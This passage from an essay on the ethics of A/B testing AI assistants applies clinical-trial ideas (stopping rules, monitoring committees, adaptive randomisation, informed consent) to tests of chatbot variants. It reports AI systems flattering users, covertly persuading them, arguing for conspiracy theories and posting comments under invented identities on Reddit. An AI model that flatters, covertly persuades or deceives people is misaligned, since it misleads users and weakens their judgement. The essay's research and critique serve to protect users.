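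The table describes a test of return visits. About 60% of users normally come back, and 1,000 more users join each arm before each look at the results. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Look | Pocock: z-score (p-value) | Gap needed | O'Brien–Fleming: z-score (p-value) | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 5.3 | 4.562 (0.000005) | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 3.7 | 3.226 (0.0013) | 5.0 |
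| 3 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 3.1 | 2.634 (0.0085) | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.6 | 2.281 (0.0228) | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.4 | 2.040 (0.0417) | 2.0 |

A steady gap of three points would end the test at the fourth look under either boundary. A gap of six points would end it at the first look under Pocock's boundary and at the second under O'Brien and Fleming's.

Pocock's boundary lets a trial stop sooner when the effect is large, but it requires stronger evidence than usual at the final analysis. A final p-value of 0.03 would not count as significant, which many clinicians find hard to accept. A trial also has to plan for more patients. In one example, it needs 200 with five looks instead of 168 with one. According to the University of Washington lecture, Pocock recommends against his own procedure. O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold is close to the usual 1.96, and their high early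 thresholds prevent a trial from ending while staff are still learning how to run it.

Both boundaries assume evenly spaced looks. Lan and DeMets later showed that researchers can decide in advance how much of the 5% false-positive risk to use by the time a given share of the data has arrived. They can then look at irregular times, which would suit a company whose traffic rises and falls.

### Why harm gets a lower bar

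A trial can use one stopping boundary for evidence that the new treatment is better and another for evidence that it is worse. *Predicting clinical trial results based on announcements of interim analyses* gives the limits for a trial with six interim looks. At the first look, the trial would stop for benefit only if the one-sided p-value was below 0.00025, but it would stop at a p-value below 0.05 if the results pointed the other way. From the third look on, it would stop if patients on the new treatment were doing even slightly worse. The protocol lists these lower limits under futility, meaning the trial has little chance of showing a benefit, but they also protect patients from harm.

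The limits differ because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A finding of benefit changes the treatment of every future patient, so the evidence has to be strong enough to persuade sceptics. When a trial stops for harm, people return to the treatment they would have had anyway. If it was a false alarm, future patients miss out on an improvement, at least for a while, but nobody in the trial gets worse care than before.

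With a low bar for harm, a company will abandon some harmless variants. If it looks at the results five times at the uncorrected 5% level, about 14% of variants that make no difference will trigger a false alarm. About half of those alarms will point to harm, so the company will abandon about 7% of such variants. That seems acceptable for an assistant, because the company can revise the variant and try again within weeks, whereas a drug company may have spent years on its product.

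Doctors stop a clinical trial early for benefit because patients in the control arm are missing a treatment that could save them. Clear evidence that a model variant gives safer advice could likewise be an ethical reason to stop an A/B test early. Higher retention is never an ethical reason to do so, because users in the control arm are not wronged by returning to the product slightly less often.

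### The data monitoring committee

In many large trials, a data monitoring committee reviews the interim results, and the doctors treating the patients don't see them. The University of Washington lecture describes a committee of three to nine outside experts, mostly doctors, with one or two statisticians and an ethicist, who usually meet once or twice a year. They check recruitment, data quality and unexpected illnesses, then compare the arms. They may recommend ending the trial if one treatment is clearly better, if one is harmful, or if the trial will probably never answer its question. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always follows their advice.

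Secrecy lets doctors keep recruiting without forming a preference from early, unreliable figures. But it can't preserve equipoise under Freedman's definition, which depends on what clinicians would think if they knew the results. The committee therefore has to judge, for everyone who can't see the data, whether a reasonable minority of informed experts would still choose the arm that is behind.

A statistical boundary can't settle when a test has to stop. Suppose the z-score at the second of five looks is 3.0, a result at least as extreme as chance alone would produce about once in 370 trials. Under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the trial would continue, but by then most experts might want the leading treatment for their own patients. Gifford's objection to clinical equipoise is that experts can agree before there is adequate proof. A committee can use the boundary to guard against flukes,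 but it also needs people who can judge how experts would read the evidence.

*Lecture 6 Intro Clinical Trials* gives priority to expertise in choosing those people, as long as they can be reasonably objective as a group. It notes that the investigators who know most about a field are often less objective about it.

### ECMO and changing the odds

In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial designed to protect patients in a different way. The patients were newborn babies who lacked oxygen because too little blood reached their lungs. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back, bypassing the heart and lungs. Several centres had reported that 80% or more of such babies survived with ECMO, while doctors believed only about 20% survived with conventional treatment. The Michigan team did not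 want to keep assigning half the babies to a treatment that seemed to be failing.

They used response-adaptive randomisation, in which the odds of assignment change during the trial to favour the arm that is doing better. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, describes the procedure, which works like drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back:

1. The urn started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
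2. After each baby, the researchers added a ball. If the baby survived, the ball was for the treatment that baby had received. If the baby died, it was for the other treatment.
3. The first baby received ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2 to 1 in favour of ECMO.
4. The second received conventional treatment and died, which made them 3 to 1.
5. The next eight babies all received ECMO and survived. By the last of them, the odds were 10 to 1.

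The trial was then complete, but the team treated two more babies with ECMO. Including those two, all 11 babies treated with ECMO survived, and the only baby on conventional treatment died.

The design had worked as intended, but it had produced almost no evidence about conventional treatment. The baby who died had been the sickest in the study. After the first two babies, there was a 27% chance (3 in 11) that the next eight would all receive ECMO, so the imbalance was not surprising. Another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies had survived with a modified form of conventional ventilation. Ware and medical colleagues in Boston concluded that the evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO, which they feared could cause brain haemorrhage.

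They ran a second trial with a simpler rule. They would randomise babies evenly until four had died in either arm, then give all later babies the other treatment. The fourth death in the conventional arm came after 19 babies had been enrolled. Six of the ten on conventional treatment had survived, compared with all nine on ECMO. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 of them survived.

Based on past records, the team expected only about 20% of babies to survive with conventional treatment, but in their own trial 60% did. Without a control group, they would have greatly overestimated ECMO's benefit. Some of Ware's colleagues thought the team should have continued to randomise after the fourth death. If the treatments had been equally good, all four deaths would have fallen in the conventional arm by chance about 5.4% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

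The two trials show that protecting participants at the expense of evidence can harm later participants. Only one baby in the Michigan trial received conventional treatment, but because that trial had not settled the question, ten more babies received it in Boston, and four of them died.

### Does shifting the odds respect equipoise?

Critics of response-adaptive randomisation argue that it violates equipoise as soon as the odds change. They hold that equal odds reflect uncertainty, so researchers who assign 70% of patients to treatment A have in effect judged A better and should stop giving anyone B. Saxman, a clinical researcher, adds that patients who enrol early bear more of the risk than those who enrol later, after the odds have improved.

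London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, replies that the critics treat the trial as if it were one doctor with one opinion. Suppose 100 experts start out evenly divided between A and B, and early results persuade 20 of B's supporters to switch. A patient who saw a random expert would now have a 70% chance of getting A. A trial that assigns each patient to A with 70% probability gives patients the same chances and also produces evidence. As long as B's remaining 30 supporters are competent and informed, B is still an acceptable treatment, so patients assigned to it are not getting care that everyone knows is worse.

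On this account, equipoise depends on whether each arm is acceptable, not on the odds of being assigned to it. This supports the adaptive trial, but it also means that giving a patient even a small chance of receiving a treatment is wrong if no competent expert would choose it for them. For the same reason, a company can't justify a harmful variant by sending it only 5% of its traffic.

London's reply answers the objection in principle, but real adaptive formulas don't take expert opinion as an input. In the Michigan trial, the urn's odds moved to 3 to 1 in favor of ECMO after two babies, and hardly any neonatologists would have changed their minds on so little evidence. This mismatch between the odds and expert opinion didn't make either ECMO or conventional treatment unacceptable, but it weakened the trial.

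How often adaptive designs fail depends on the design. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, simulated trials of 200 patients in which one treatment succeeded 25% of the time and the other 35%. They compared several ways of assigning patients, including Thompson sampling, which sets each arm's odds to the current probability that it is the better one:

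| Method | Average number of successes | Chance of putting over 20 more patients in the worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 60 | 7% |
| Urn rule used in Michigan | 61 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% |
| Everyone in the better arm | 70 | 0% |

Compared with assigning patients by coin toss, Thompson sampling helped five more patients on average, but it was twice as likely to assign many of them to the worse treatment. The urn rule reduced that risk but had little benefit.

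Robertson and colleagues argue that the right choice depends partly on how many people outside the trial will benefit from the answer. With a rare childhood cancer, a large share of all patients may be in the trial, so the treatment participants receive matters a great deal. But if 10,000 of an assistant's 500 million users take part in a test, a reliable answer matters to 50,000 times as many people as took part. Fixed odds with a strict limit on harm therefore seem better for most tests of assistants.

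### Guardrails, bandits and automatic shutdown

To protect a running test at a technology company, Kohavi and Longbotham recommend starting with a small share of users and tracking guardrail metrics, which alert the team to unusual differences between the arms, such as lost click data. Automatic shutdown goes further by ending the test.

Such limits can protect users as well as revenue. Microsoft's Bing tested extra links inside adverts, aiming to raise revenue without degrading key measures of user engagement. The links raised revenue but slowed the page and worsened those measures. When the team made room for the links by showing fewer adverts, the harm to users disappeared and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year. The guardrail worked because people use a search engine less when it gets slower. Flattery from an AI model can bring people back more often, so an engagement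 guardrail would not detect it.

Routine data cleaning can hide harm. Kohavi and Longbotham suggest removing or capping extreme values to make a test more sensitive, because a "user" who clicks 1,000 times an hour is probably a bot. But someone who sends an AI assistant 500 messages a day may be in the middle of a delusion. Capping the count at 100 makes the average more stable but hides this warning sign.

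Bandit algorithms, such as the popular Thompson sampling, are the industry's form of response-adaptive randomisation. The ECMO trial had an ethical reason to adjust the odds of each treatment according to survival, because doing so favoured the babies. A bandit that adjusts the odds according to return visits uses the same mathematics but lacks that ethical argument, because it favours whichever variant brings people back. If 63% of users return to a flattering variant and 60% to the current model, the algorithm will gradually send nearly everyone to the flattering one.

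Bandits are also less reliable when conditions change. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of two equally good treatments in which patients' chances improved by 24 percentage points during the trial. One adaptive rule then gave a false alarm almost 25% of the time, instead of 5%. Only large drifts raise the rate this much. Kohavi and Longbotham advise engineers to keep the split of users between arms fixed for a related reason. If weekend users behave differently and the split changes on Friday, the arms end up with different mixtures of people.

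Anytime-valid tests are better suited to constant monitoring because they keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen level no matter how often people look at the results or when they stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to audits of AI systems and explains them as a form of betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a model is good enough. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The gambler's running total is called an e-process.

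Suppose the claim is that a variant agrees with no more than 12% of users' false statements, and the gambler suspects the rate is 20%. The total is multiplied by 20/12 each time the variant agrees and by 80/88 each time it doesn't. If the variant agrees with 24 of the first 120 false statements, the total is about $22 and the company should stop. The company could have checked the total after every conversation without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

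Zhou and colleagues use this method to search for any sizeable group of cases in which a model falls below a standard, even if its average is good. They can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Looking for the worst-served group is closer to what vulnerable users need than comparing averages. But passing the audit means little if the auditor is not good at finding failures.

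| Safeguard | What it reacts to | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail metrics and automatic shutdown | Errors and falls in speed, revenue or use | The product, and people when a bad product drives them away |
| Bandit algorithm | Whatever outcome the company chooses | The person if the outcome is welfare, the product if it is engagement |
| Anytime-valid test | Whatever outcome the company chooses | The conclusion, against false alarms |
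| Data monitoring committee | Deaths, side effects and clear benefit | The person, and the reliability of the trial |

A company could use these tools to protect people, but it would have to add a measure of harm and make that measure grounds for ending a test.

### How many users it takes to find a rare harm

Suppose that in a given month 0.15% of users have a conversation that shows signs of a crisis, and that a new variant doubles this to 0.30%. The number of users needed in each arm is approximately:

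n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 0.0015 and 0.0030, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.00449 ÷ 0.00000225, or about 15,600 users per arm.

| Rate with the current model | Rate with the variant | Users per arm | Extra people harmed during the test |
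|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.30% | 15,600 | 23 or 24 |
| 0.07% | 0.14% | 33,600 | 23 or 24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 23 or 24 |
| 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 | 86 |

The last column is the number of users in the variant's arm multiplied by the increase in the rate. When the rate of a rare harm doubles, this comes to about 7.84 × 3, or 24, however rare the harm is. A company that relies on a live test to detect a doubling of suicide attempts must therefore be prepared for about 24 additional attempts. It can reduce that number by accepting weaker evidence of harm. In the first example, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 12,300 users per arm, and 18 extra people are harmed. Interim looks at the data can reduce the number further when the effect is large.

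A small test exposes fewer people but usually misses the problem. With 5,000 users per arm, the company would expect 7 or 8 crises in one arm and 15 in the other, and it would miss the doubling about two times in three. Even if none of 5,000 users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would be 300,000 people among 500 million users.

A smaller test is safer for its participants but more dangerous for everyone who uses the assistant afterwards. Equipoise doesn't remove this dilemma, because experts may honestly disagree about a variant before the test, and the test may then be too small to show which of them was right.

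Offline tests avoid part of the problem. By the same formula, about 325 prompts per model are enough to distinguish a variant that agrees with 20% of false statements from one that agrees with 12%. But researchers can't tell from a difference in answers how many people will act on them.

For the rarest harms, the company could keep a random group on the old model after launch. One per cent of 500 million users is five million people, which is more than enough to detect a change from 1 to 2 in 100,000. This can't prevent the first cases, since nearly everyone is already using the new model, but it gives the company a reliable way to find out that the harm is happening and reverse the launch.

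All of these figures apply only if the company can recognise the harm. If its software detects only half of the crises in each arm, the test in the first example needs about 31,300 users per arm instead of 15,600.

### Harms that appear after weeks

Checking results frequently can't detect harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose 1,000 people a day join a test, and the variant makes some of them dependent on it after three weeks. A dashboard that updates every fifteen minutes would still show good results for those three weeks. By day 28, the company would have exposed 28,000 people, but only the first 7,000 would have used the variant long enough to be affected.

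Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running an A/B test for at least one full week, and longer if the novelty of a change might wear off. Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggests that a week is too short for testing friendlier assistants. It ran for a month, by which time a typical A/B test would have ended.

When an outcome is slow to appear, drug researchers sometimes use an earlier sign instead. Robertson and colleagues mention a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine that adjusted patients' odds of getting each treatment based on an earlier result. A company could similarly track how often people cancel plans to keep talking to the assistant, or say that nobody else understands them. Such signs can mislead, as lower distress did in Slingshot's simulations, so the company would need to check that the early sign predicts the later harm.

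It is safer to give the variant to a few hundred people, wait until the slow effects would have appeared, and only then add more. The company also has to follow people after the test ends, including those who have stopped using the product. Kohavi and Longbotham warn that analysing only people who stay active for months introduces survivorship bias, and in a wellbeing test the missing users may be the ones who fared worst.

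Waiting slows development, so companies will resist it. The delay is justified only when there is some reason to expect effects that take time to appear, as there is with friendliness and flattery. Companies would be right to resist waiting on a layout change, because nobody expects a menu to cause dependence after a month.

### What a stopping rule for an assistant would specify

For the warmer variant, a company could write a rule like this before the test begins. The numbers are illustrative.

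| What the rule has to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Measures of harm | Agreement with false statements, conversations that show signs of crisis, and survey scores for attachment and loneliness |
| Timing of looks | After every sampled conversation for false statements, weekly for crises, and after 2, 4 and 8 weeks for the surveys |
| Limit for harm | An e-process reaches 20 for false statements, or a one-sided p-value falls below 0.05 for any other measure |
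| Single cases | Pause if the variant encourages someone to harm themselves or stop necessary medication |
| Limit for benefit | O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, applied to the quality of users' decisions and never to return visits |
| Size and length | 500 users per arm for the first eight weeks, then up to 15,600 |
| After a stop | Return everyone to the current model and follow them for another eight weeks |

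Checking several measures against low limits will produce false alarms, and a team may be tempted to raise the limits after the first one. It should decide beforehand how many good variants it is willing to lose to false alarms and how to count people who don't answer the surveys. If the loneliest users drop out, the average loneliness of those who remain will fall, and the variant will seem to have helped.

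In an arm of 15,600 people, about 23 would have a crisis in a month even with the current model, so one crisis is not evidence against the variant, though what the variant said to that person may be. A rule for pausing the test after a single case should therefore depend on the assistant's behaviour, which staff can read and judge, and not only on what happened to the user.

A rule of this kind would have helped OpenAI in April 2025. The flattering update did well on the measures in its A/B test, so no limit on those measures would have ended the test. A limit on how often the model agreed with false or dangerous statements could have ended it before the launch. The expert testers would also not have had to argue against good test results based only on a feeling.

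## What users have agreed to

A test that is in equipoise and has a sensible stopping rule can still assign people to an arm without asking them. Patients in a clinical trial must also give informed consent, which means agreeing to take part after learning what the trial involves. Companies that run A/B tests usually rely instead on the terms of service that users accepted when they signed up.

### The parts of informed consent

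The US rules for research on people are in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. They generally don't bind a company that pays to test its own product, but they describe in detail what consent consists of:

- Disclosure means telling people that they are in a study, what it is for, how long it lasts, what will happen to them, what risks the researchers foresee and what alternatives they have.
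- Understanding requires more than handing over the facts. Researchers have to begin with the points most likely to help someone decide, and use language that person can follow.
- Voluntariness means that nobody pressures people to join, and that those who refuse lose nothing they would otherwise have had.
- Freedom to withdraw means that people can leave at any time without a penalty.

A study can have equipoise or consent without the other, because equipoise depends on what experts know about the arms and consent depends on what participants know and accept. If a hospital secretly tossed a coin to choose between two blood pressure drugs that specialists rated equally, every patient would get good treatment, but none would have agreed to be assigned at random.

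Challenge trials have consent without equipoise, at least in London's strict sense. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. Experts may not know whether the vaccine will work, but they would agree that everyone in the trial would be safer not taking part. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) list the safeguards that make such trials acceptable, including a detailed explanation of the risks, the lowest dose that works, close medical supervision and the right to leave. They argue that online studies that expose people to misinformation or bots need similar safeguards.

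### Whether consent can make up for a worse arm

Challenge trials suggest that people can agree to something no expert would recommend for them. The argument runs:

1. Competent adults may take risks for their own reasons, including a wish to help others.
2. A researcher who explains a risk honestly, and accepts a refusal, leaves that decision to them.
3. The researcher therefore doesn't wrong people by giving them a worse arm that they have agreed to.

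This argument is convincing when the risk is small. Someone who knows that an assistant may flatter them for two weeks, and wants to help study the effects of flattery, has little reason to complain afterwards.

US ethics boards can't accept the conclusion in general. Under the same rules, a board must find that researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Consent is a further requirement, so a board can't approve a study that is too dangerous just because participants signed a form. This could seem paternalistic, since the board may overrule adults who fully understand the risk.

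There are good reasons, though, to limit what consent can justify in tests of assistants. The second premise holds only if people can still change their minds. A volunteer whose drug causes pain knows that something is wrong and can leave, but one whose assistant keeps endorsing their plans may have no such warning, because flattery affects the judgement they would use to decide whether to stay. Attachment also makes leaving harder, and in Kirk and colleagues' experiment it remained after the assistant's appeal had faded.

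Consent also covers only the person who gives it. If a variant convinces a user that they were right in a quarrel, it affects the partner waiting for an apology, who never agreed to the test. Sen and colleagues treat risks to outsiders as a separate matter in challenge trials, where a volunteer might infect someone else.

Consent can replace equipoise when the likely harm is small, reversible and mostly confined to the volunteer, but it can't justify testing a variant that encourages people to stop taking medication they need.

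Honest disclosure would probably prevent some tests. A company testing whether flattery increases retention would have to tell users, "We want to find out whether praising you more makes you use the product more." If the company expects most users to refuse once they are told this, it has a strong reason not to run the test without telling them.

### What accepting the terms of service amounts to

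| Part of consent | Under US research rules | When a user accepts typical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks of this study | At most, a general statement that the company tests and changes its product |
| Understanding | A short, clear explanation of the main points | A long legal document that most people don't read |
| Voluntariness | Refusing costs nothing | Refusing means not using the product |
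| Withdrawal | People can leave the study whenever they like | People can leave only by giving up the product, and don't know that a test is running |
| Legal rights | Researchers may not ask people to waive them | Terms often limit the company's liability |

Accepting the terms doesn't meet the requirement in any row of the table. Even the general permission that US rules call "broad consent" covers only the storage and reuse of personal data and biological samples. Researchers can't use it to get advance permission for unspecified experiments on a person.

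Terms of service are still useful as a warning that the product will change and that the company measures how people use it. Most people would want to know little more than that about a test of a menu, and nobody would read a separate consent form for every test on a large website. This is a reason to think that some tests don't need informed consent, but it doesn't show that users have given it. The developer who objected to Anthropic's test of plan mode had presumably accepted the terms too.

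### Facebook's emotion experiment

Facebook's best-known experiment tested whether emotions spread between people online. For one week in January 2012, the company used an algorithm to filter emotional posts out of people's news feeds, according to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback*. *Informed consent in social media research* (Chiong, 2014) puts the number of users at 689,003. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about 0.1% fewer positive words in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts used about 0.07% fewer negative words.

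The results appeared in a scientific journal in June 2014 and caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main objections were that users had given no consent beyond the standard terms of service and that nobody outside the project had meaningfully reviewed its ethics.

Facebook's experiment may well have been in equipoise. If moods are contagious, removing cheerful posts makes people sadder, but a rival theory held that friends' good news makes people feel left out. Experts could therefore have honestly disagreed about which feed was better for users. The complaint about consent would still apply even if Facebook had met Freedman's standard.

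Risk was a weaker objection because the average effect was tiny. However, Facebook learned this only by running the test, and an average over so many people could hide harm to a few users who were already depressed and saw a gloomier feed.

The journal published an "editorial expression of concern" in which its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out, as Chow reported in *Journal responds after controversial Facebook emotion study*. Verma added that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal research rules. The privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and Senator Mark Warner asked the commission to investigate, according to EPIC's *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)*.

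### Koko's messages of support

Koko runs a service where people in distress receive short, anonymous messages of support from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help about 4,000 people. The person replying could ask for a draft, then send it, edit it or write something else. Morris said recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages people wrote on their own, and that response times fell by half.

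Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris explained that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. Many understood Morris's first posts to mean that vulnerable people had received machine-written comfort without knowing it, which would also have been deceptive. Morris replied that nobody had been chatting with GPT-3 unawares and that the feature was opt-in. The people writing the replies clearly chose to use it, but it is less clear that every recipient, who was the one in distress, had understood and accepted it beforehand.

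The results are also weak evidence. The helpers decided when to use a draft, so Koko was not comparing randomly assigned groups, and a high rating doesn't show that anyone recovered faster. The reaction to disclosure is a better reason for a company to tell people than to keep quiet, since many evidently cared who had written to them.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the author's mind, the author awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of comment:

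| Who or what wrote the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| A model that saw only the post | 17% |
| A model that also received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| A model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Human commenters | 3% |

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that people later deleted. They also didn't randomise the comparison with human commenters, so the size of the AI's advantage is uncertain. Giving the AI personal profiles, the most intrusive part of the design, had no clear advantage over showing it the post alone.

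This experiment with AI-generated comments on Reddit drew objections because nobody had agreed to take part and the forum banned such comments. The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They also said that people on the forum ask for counterarguments, and that the research team had checked every comment for harm.

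Their defence doesn't cover the deception. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, examined 1,532 of the comments and found first-person claims to a social, professional or personal identity in 43%. The researchers may have needed to hide that a machine was writing, but they could have studied AI arguments without inventing a rape victim. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that they also falsely told the model that profiled users that those users had given informed consent.

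People disagreed most about the risk. The university called it minimal, while the information scientist Casey Fiesler said that manipulating people without consent was not low risk and had caused harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they can't trust that they are talking to humans. The risk to most individuals was probably small, but the damage to the forum seems more serious. Consent from each post's author would not have prevented that damage, because other people read the comments too.

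The moderators learned of the experiment on March 17, 2025, and told the forum on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the committee has since promised stricter reviews.

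### When an ethics board can waive consent

US rules don't always require informed consent. An ethics board may waive it if the study meets all of these conditions:

- It involves no more than minimal risk, which means risk no greater than that of ordinary life or routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
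- The researchers will give people more information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Studies that use identifiable personal data must meet another condition. Since FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), US review boards can also waive consent for minimal-risk studies of drugs and medical devices.

An assistant might be tested in three ways. A tone test compares a brisk style with a relaxed one, a sycophancy test compares the current model with a more agreeable one, and a persuasion test compares the current model with one that pushes a political view without saying so.

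| Condition | Tone test | Sycophancy test | Persuasion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Yes | Only if it excludes health, money and relationships | Doubtful |
| Impracticable with consent | Arguably | No | No |
| No harm to rights or welfare | Yes | Doubtful, since people rely on the answers | No, since people have a right to know who is trying to influence them |
| Information afterwards | A line in the release notes | An explanation and a correction of false answers | An explanation, the topic and the arguments on the other side |
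| Could a board waive consent? | Probably | No | No |

A board should compare the risk of the sycophancy test with the risks of ordinary life apart from AI assistants. A company might argue that the test is no riskier than ordinary life, because friends flatter people and most assistants already do so. But counting assistants' flattery as part of ordinary life would make the standard depend on how bad existing products are. If every company made its assistant more agreeable, a still more agreeable variant would always count as normal.

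Companies are likely to argue, as the Zurich team did, that getting consent is impracticable. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, weakened that argument by studying covert persuasion with consent. They told people beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, then had 3,160 of them use a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

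The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. At that rate, a company with 500 million users would still get about 445,000 volunteers, far more than the 15,600 per arm needed to detect a doubling of crises in the earlier example. The company could probably enroll a larger share, since it can ask people inside a product they already use.

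About 83% of the volunteers in the experiment had voted in 2024, compared with 73% of those invited. A company's volunteers would also differ from its other users, and might like AI more. This would make the results less general, but the study would still be feasible.

### When telling people changes the result

Asking for informed consent can also bias a study's results. If a company tells users that their assistant may flatter them, they may discount its praise, and the company will then underestimate how flattery affects users who weren't warned. Conlon and Schwardmann think that many people already discount some of this praise.

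One remedy is to ask people to agree in advance that some information will be withheld. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) exempts some brief, harmless behavioural studies of adults from the usual requirements. When researchers mislead participants about a study's purpose, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled. A company could ask volunteers to agree to this statement: "For the next four weeks we will vary how your assistant responds. Some versions may be less accurate. We will tell you what we changed at the end." This would disclose the risk while withholding the hypothesis and which version each person receives.

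Persuasion researchers already run studies in which people consent without knowing which condition they will be in. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for example, participants gave informed consent but did not learn whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

Velez and colleagues' results suggest that a general warning doesn't ruin such an experiment. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, partly because 40% of those assigned to it never encountered the topic. People could still be persuaded despite the warning, since one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations. Those assigned to covert persuasion also noticed little of it. On a five-point scale, their agreement that the assistant was trying to persuade them was only 0.13 points higher than the control group's.

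The warning may still have reduced both effects. It should have been more specific, because "You might encounter persuasive information" doesn't make clear that a user's own assistant may secretly argue against them. A fuller warning might make people more suspicious.

Giving every arm the same warning solves part of the problem. If users in each arm are equally suspicious, a company can still use random assignment to learn which variant has the larger effect among forewarned users, though the difference may be smaller than it would be among users who weren't warned. The company can also wait for the suspicion to fade. Velez and colleagues had participants use the unmodified assistant for four weeks before the experiment began.

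### Alternatives to a consent form for every test

Opt-in trials that randomise their volunteers come closest to informed consent. They are the right default for tests of sycophancy and persuasion, as long as the company describes the risks and doesn't use extra features to pressure people into joining.

Users would tire of being asked about each test, so a company could offer standing consent. A user would agree once, in the settings, to tests of the assistant's style that last no more than eight weeks. The agreement would exclude tests of political persuasion and any version that specialists consider worse. If it covered anything the company might want to try, it would be no better than the terms of service. People forget such agreements, so the company should remind them every few months and show a small sign whenever they are in a test. The sign need not show which arm they are in.

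With notice and an opt-out, the company announces a test and includes everyone who doesn't object. This gives a much more representative sample than asking people to opt in, because most people leave default settings alone. For the same reason, silence is poor evidence of agreement. Some people won't have seen the notice, and others won't have understood it. An opt-out suits low-risk tests that users may still care about, such as having the assistant ask more follow-up questions, but it is not enough for a variant that might mislead them.

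Debriefing means telling people afterwards what the researchers did and correcting any false beliefs. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants consented at the start, then learned at the end whether their persuader was human or AI and which quiz answers were correct.

There is good evidence that careful debriefing can reverse false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a second conversation, an AI revealed the deception and rebutted each false claim, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then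 fell by 15.4. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour went from 49% to 99%, then to 10%.

But these participants got their corrections in the same session. After a month-long A/B test, a company would have to find the false answers among thousands of conversations, and users might ignore its message. By then, some users might have sent an angry letter or left a job, which no correction can undo. Sen and colleagues note that debriefing is difficult in large or anonymous online studies, though a company, unlike the Zurich team, can contact its account holders directly.

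Even a perfect debriefing cannot replace consent, because it comes too late for users to refuse to take part in the test. It works best alongside consent, and the company should also let users remove their data once they know what it was for.

### Children and people in crisis

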